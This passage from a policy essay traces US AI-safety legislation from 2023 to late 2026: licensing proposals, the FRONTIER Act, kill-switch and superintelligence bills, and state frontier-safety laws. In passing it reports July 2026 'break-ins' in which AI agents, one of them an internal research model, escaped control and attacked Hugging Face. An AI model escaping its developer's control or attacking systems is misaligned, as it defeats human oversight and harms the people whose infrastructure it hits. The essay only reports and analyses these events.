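The number of bills can change when interest does not. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering research funding, cybersecurity, education and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the two representatives split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Someone counting bills would see 11 signs of interest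 instead of one. Stanford HAI's count of national laws can understate interest, because it counts a large law with many AI provisions only once.

The totals also do not show which way policy is moving. In April 2025 Montana passed a law that limits the state's power to restrict computing, including AI. That law counts the same as a California law that makes developers disclose their safety plans. The number of federal AI regulations hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although the new administration reversed the government's policy. The 2025 count includes the administration's order replacing the previous president's AI safety rules.

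Parliaments also do a good deal of work on AI that never becomes law. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) lists inquiries, reports and resolutions in 67 countries. An Australian Senate committee, for instance, held six public hearings on AI and in November 2024 recommended legislation for high-risk uses. A count of Australian laws would miss this work. But the list only grows as parliaments report new activity, so it can't show attention fading.

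### Licensing from 2023 to 2025

Tracking a single proposal avoids some of these problems. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. He also suggested testing whether a model could copy itself or escape onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did three years later. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred regulating particular uses of AI to creating a new agency.

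Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took up the idea on 8 September 2023 with a framework in which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The joint letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* followed seven weeks later. Within six months of Altman's testimony, a leading developer, a senator from each party and two campaign groups had backed licensing. Congress did not enact the scheme.

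On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval to release a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This may contradict his 2023 position less than it seems to, since he had then wanted licenses only for models above a threshold, and he may have thought current models were below it. Still, supporters of licensing could no longer cite him as an ally. His change of position is poor evidence that the public had lost interest, because the share of Americans concerned about extinction was rising that spring.

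Blumenthal and Hawley kept working on the issue but changed what they asked for. Their bill of September 2025 would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part. Developers would not need an official to approve a model before its release. A year later, the two senators were pressing for a vote on the bill. Their attention had lasted three years, through long periods when few people were searching for information about AI and extinction.

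The United States briefly had a licensing rule for exporting AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. The rule would not have required permission to train a model or release it to Americans. According to Stanford HAI, the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

### Licensing in the bills of late 2026

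By the autumn of 2026, most of the leading proposals called for developers to disclose and test, and allowed the government to intervene once it saw a danger. The table draws on summaries from WLRN (*With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026) and Baker Botts (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

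| Proposal | What developers must do | What the government could stop or punish |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Report incidents, assess risks and accept independent audits | Commerce secretary could suspend work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents |
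| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans and accept outside reviews | Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Casar) | Pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Release of superintelligence |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned by Ro Khanna) | Build no models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Employees who deploy "unauthorized systems" could face criminal penalties |

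Khanna's planned bill comes closest to licensing, because its reference to unauthorized systems implies that somebody would have the power to authorize them. The Sanders–Casar bill could lead to licensing if the new agency received that power. Both bills start from a ban or a pause, which makes them stricter than the 2023 framework and probably harder to pass.

The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill, would license the outside organizations that assess AI companies, whereas the 2023 idea was to license the developers. A researcher who searched bills for the word "license" might therefore wrongly conclude that the 2023 idea had survived.

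Licensing differs from these milder bills largely in who has to prove what. Under licensing, a company must convince an official that a model is safe enough before going ahead. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must convince a judge that a model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

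The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends this second approach. It argues that a developer should not have to prove a negative, and that an administration with broad power to shut down models would use that power against companies whose models produced content it disliked. Supporters of licensing can reply that evidence of a near-term catastrophe may come too late to be useful. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. After the July break-ins, officials would therefore have had to argue in court about what the agents might have done next.

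Some versions of licensing would require a license only for release. They would not have covered one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, because it was an internal research system. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a company's internal use of a model, but only after the Commerce secretary had recognized the danger.

### Milder measures since 2023

Congress failed to pass a licensing law, and weaker measures had mixed results. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue or revoke such an order without Congress.

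California took longer and got a more durable result. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. He then commissioned a report from experts, who warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms". One year to the day after his veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

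Newsom signed SB 53 twenty-eight months after the extinction statement and ten months before the break-ins. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low at the time, although a teenager's suicide had just raised interest in AI regulation. So a frontier safety law can pass without widespread alarm about extinction, at least in a state where its sponsor stays in office and tries again. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and plans to propose federal safety standards there.

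State laws survived several attempts to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again later that year. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, no Democrats supported the new provision, and prominent Republicans, including Hawley, criticized it. In remarks published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren of California noted that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to congressional leaders against such a measure. She also opposed it, though she thought Newsom was right to veto some of California's AI legislation.

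Trump then turned to executive action, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. None of the three states requires developers to seek permission before training or releasing a model.

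Some of these gains depend on what Congress does next. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, and its transparency and auditing rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If it passed, supporters of its safety rules would need lawmakers' attention again around 2029 to keep them. AI companies might help, since they would want to renew the freeze on state laws.

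### The renaming of the AI summits

Governments have held four large international summits on AI since the warnings began, and the summits' names seem to show a declining focus on safety. They were the AI Safety Summit in Britain (November 2023), the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea (May 2024), the AI Action Summit in France (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in India (February 2026). At the summit in France, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed.

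But a summit's name is weak evidence, because the host chooses it and may want to attract investors or countries that care more about access to AI. The Seoul meeting had already dropped "safety" from its title, yet Stanford HAI reports pledges there for additional AI safety institutes in eight countries and the European Union. Legislation did not follow the change in names either. Six months after the Paris summit, the European Union began applying rules that require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess those risks.

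The Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, which looked like a retreat from safety. A year later, the center was still working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have given it a legal basis and $300 million over three years. The number of staff at the center and the number of models they test would be a better measure than its name. All of these names date from before the break-ins, so they can't be used to measure the attention that followed.

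### Congress from September to December 2026

When OpenAI disclosed the break-ins on 21 July, Obernolte and Trahan's proposal had been public for seven weeks. They introduced the FRONTIER Act two days later, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Kingdon would say that at least one solution was ready when the problem became visible.

In the week after Coxon's resignation on 8 September, members of both parties started new talks and revived older bills. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI before leaving. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

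Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, for a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by the companies. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. That same day, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess.

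Obernolte was more hopeful. On 17 September he said the FRONTIER Act could get a hearing in November, and that the House might vote in December on a package combining it with the 11 bills from his draft. The House Science Committee had approved those 11 bills in July, but none had reached the floor, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

The White House moved faster, but only with a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. CityNews reports that the accord relied largely on measures such as internal and external auditors and did not rule out later regulation. Legislators could take it as a reason to wait to see whether the companies kept their promises, though critics could use any new incident to argue that self-policing had failed.

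On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most voters in NBC's exit poll said data centers mattered to their vote. Two days later, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to the party's leaders, asking them to keep allies of large technology companies from leading committees that handle AI. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports an estimate that AI came up in 40 percent of congressional races.

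The Senate's first AI-related floor vote after the election came on 9 November, when senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change energy permitting and direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers.

Work on frontier safety also continued. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members, who plan to advise Congress whenever an AI system malfunctions. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November. Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of recursive self-improvement.

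Democrats disagreed about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, complaining of a perception that "we haven't done anything" since senators began convening technology leaders in 2023. Chris Van Hollen, who was running against Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, supported a joint committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, also objected to taking the issue away from existing committees, but hoped for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk. Schumer won re-election as leader on 1 December without saying where he stood on the committee.

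Meanwhile, a scandal over Nvidia and Chinese access to its chips took up much of the time Congress had for AI. The company's chief executive appeared at two hearings in early December, one private and one public. Both would count as AI hearings, although their main subject was export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised for 2027. Of its four most recent entries on 1 December, two concerned Nvidia, one government surveillance and one Google's dealings with schools. But the scandal may also have helped people who want rules for frontier AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Nvidia as proof that technology companies can't police themselves.

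On 4 December, lawmakers still had no consensus on the main ideas for a bill, including whether federal law should override state law and whether to create a new Senate committee. That week Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI development should be treated as a national emergency, and warned that people might lose control of the technology. Senators had rarely heard that argument there before 2026.

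### Causes of delay besides fading attention

Congress had passed no frontier safety law 87 days after Coxon resigned, but its members were writing more proposals in November than in July. Fading attention is therefore a poor explanation for the delay up to that point. The delay had several other causes, most of which predated the autumn.

Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he was already asking for an AI select committee in February 2025 and that existing committees were resisting. More attention to AI may have made this jurisdiction dispute worse, because a committee chair has more to gain from controlling an issue that voters care about.

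Democrats had also been divided before the break-ins. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping rules. After the election, those who wanted sweeping rules had less reason to compromise because they could expect a friendlier House and Senate in January.

The electoral calendar also delayed action. Coxon resigned less than two weeks before the House left for a six-week recess. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027. Counts of new AI bills will probably jump that month, but much of the increase will be reintroduced bills.

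Congress can move quickly when it has a narrow bill and willing negotiators. In June 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Solender lists that law among recent bipartisan successes that followed crises. After the AI crisis in July 2026, there was no equally narrow compromise that leaders of both parties were willing to bring to a vote before the recess.

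The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Major AI companies and investors had set aside more than $200 million for the 2026 elections by December 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Industry supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress that began in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018. Neither figure shows that lobbying stopped a bill. Companies also want different things from lawmakers. Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate itself but also set a national standard overriding some state laws.

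Industry may have had more influence on what the bills contain than on when they pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. Licensing has not had support from both groups since Altman withdrew his. That would help explain why milder measures replaced it even as public concern recovered.

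A veto threat could delay a law longer than any of these. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republican votes to pass one. If Trump vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of both chambers to override him (The Rio Times, *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees*, 2026). If every member votes and every Democrat is in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

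The Cato Institute welcomes this because it expects only narrow bills to survive. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework. Its stated priorities include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and respecting intellectual property, so a bill that fits it might omit most of the risks raised in the frontier warnings. Supporters of a stricter law could instead wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, more than two years after Coxon's warning. The bills to license recombinant DNA research lost momentum in much less time.
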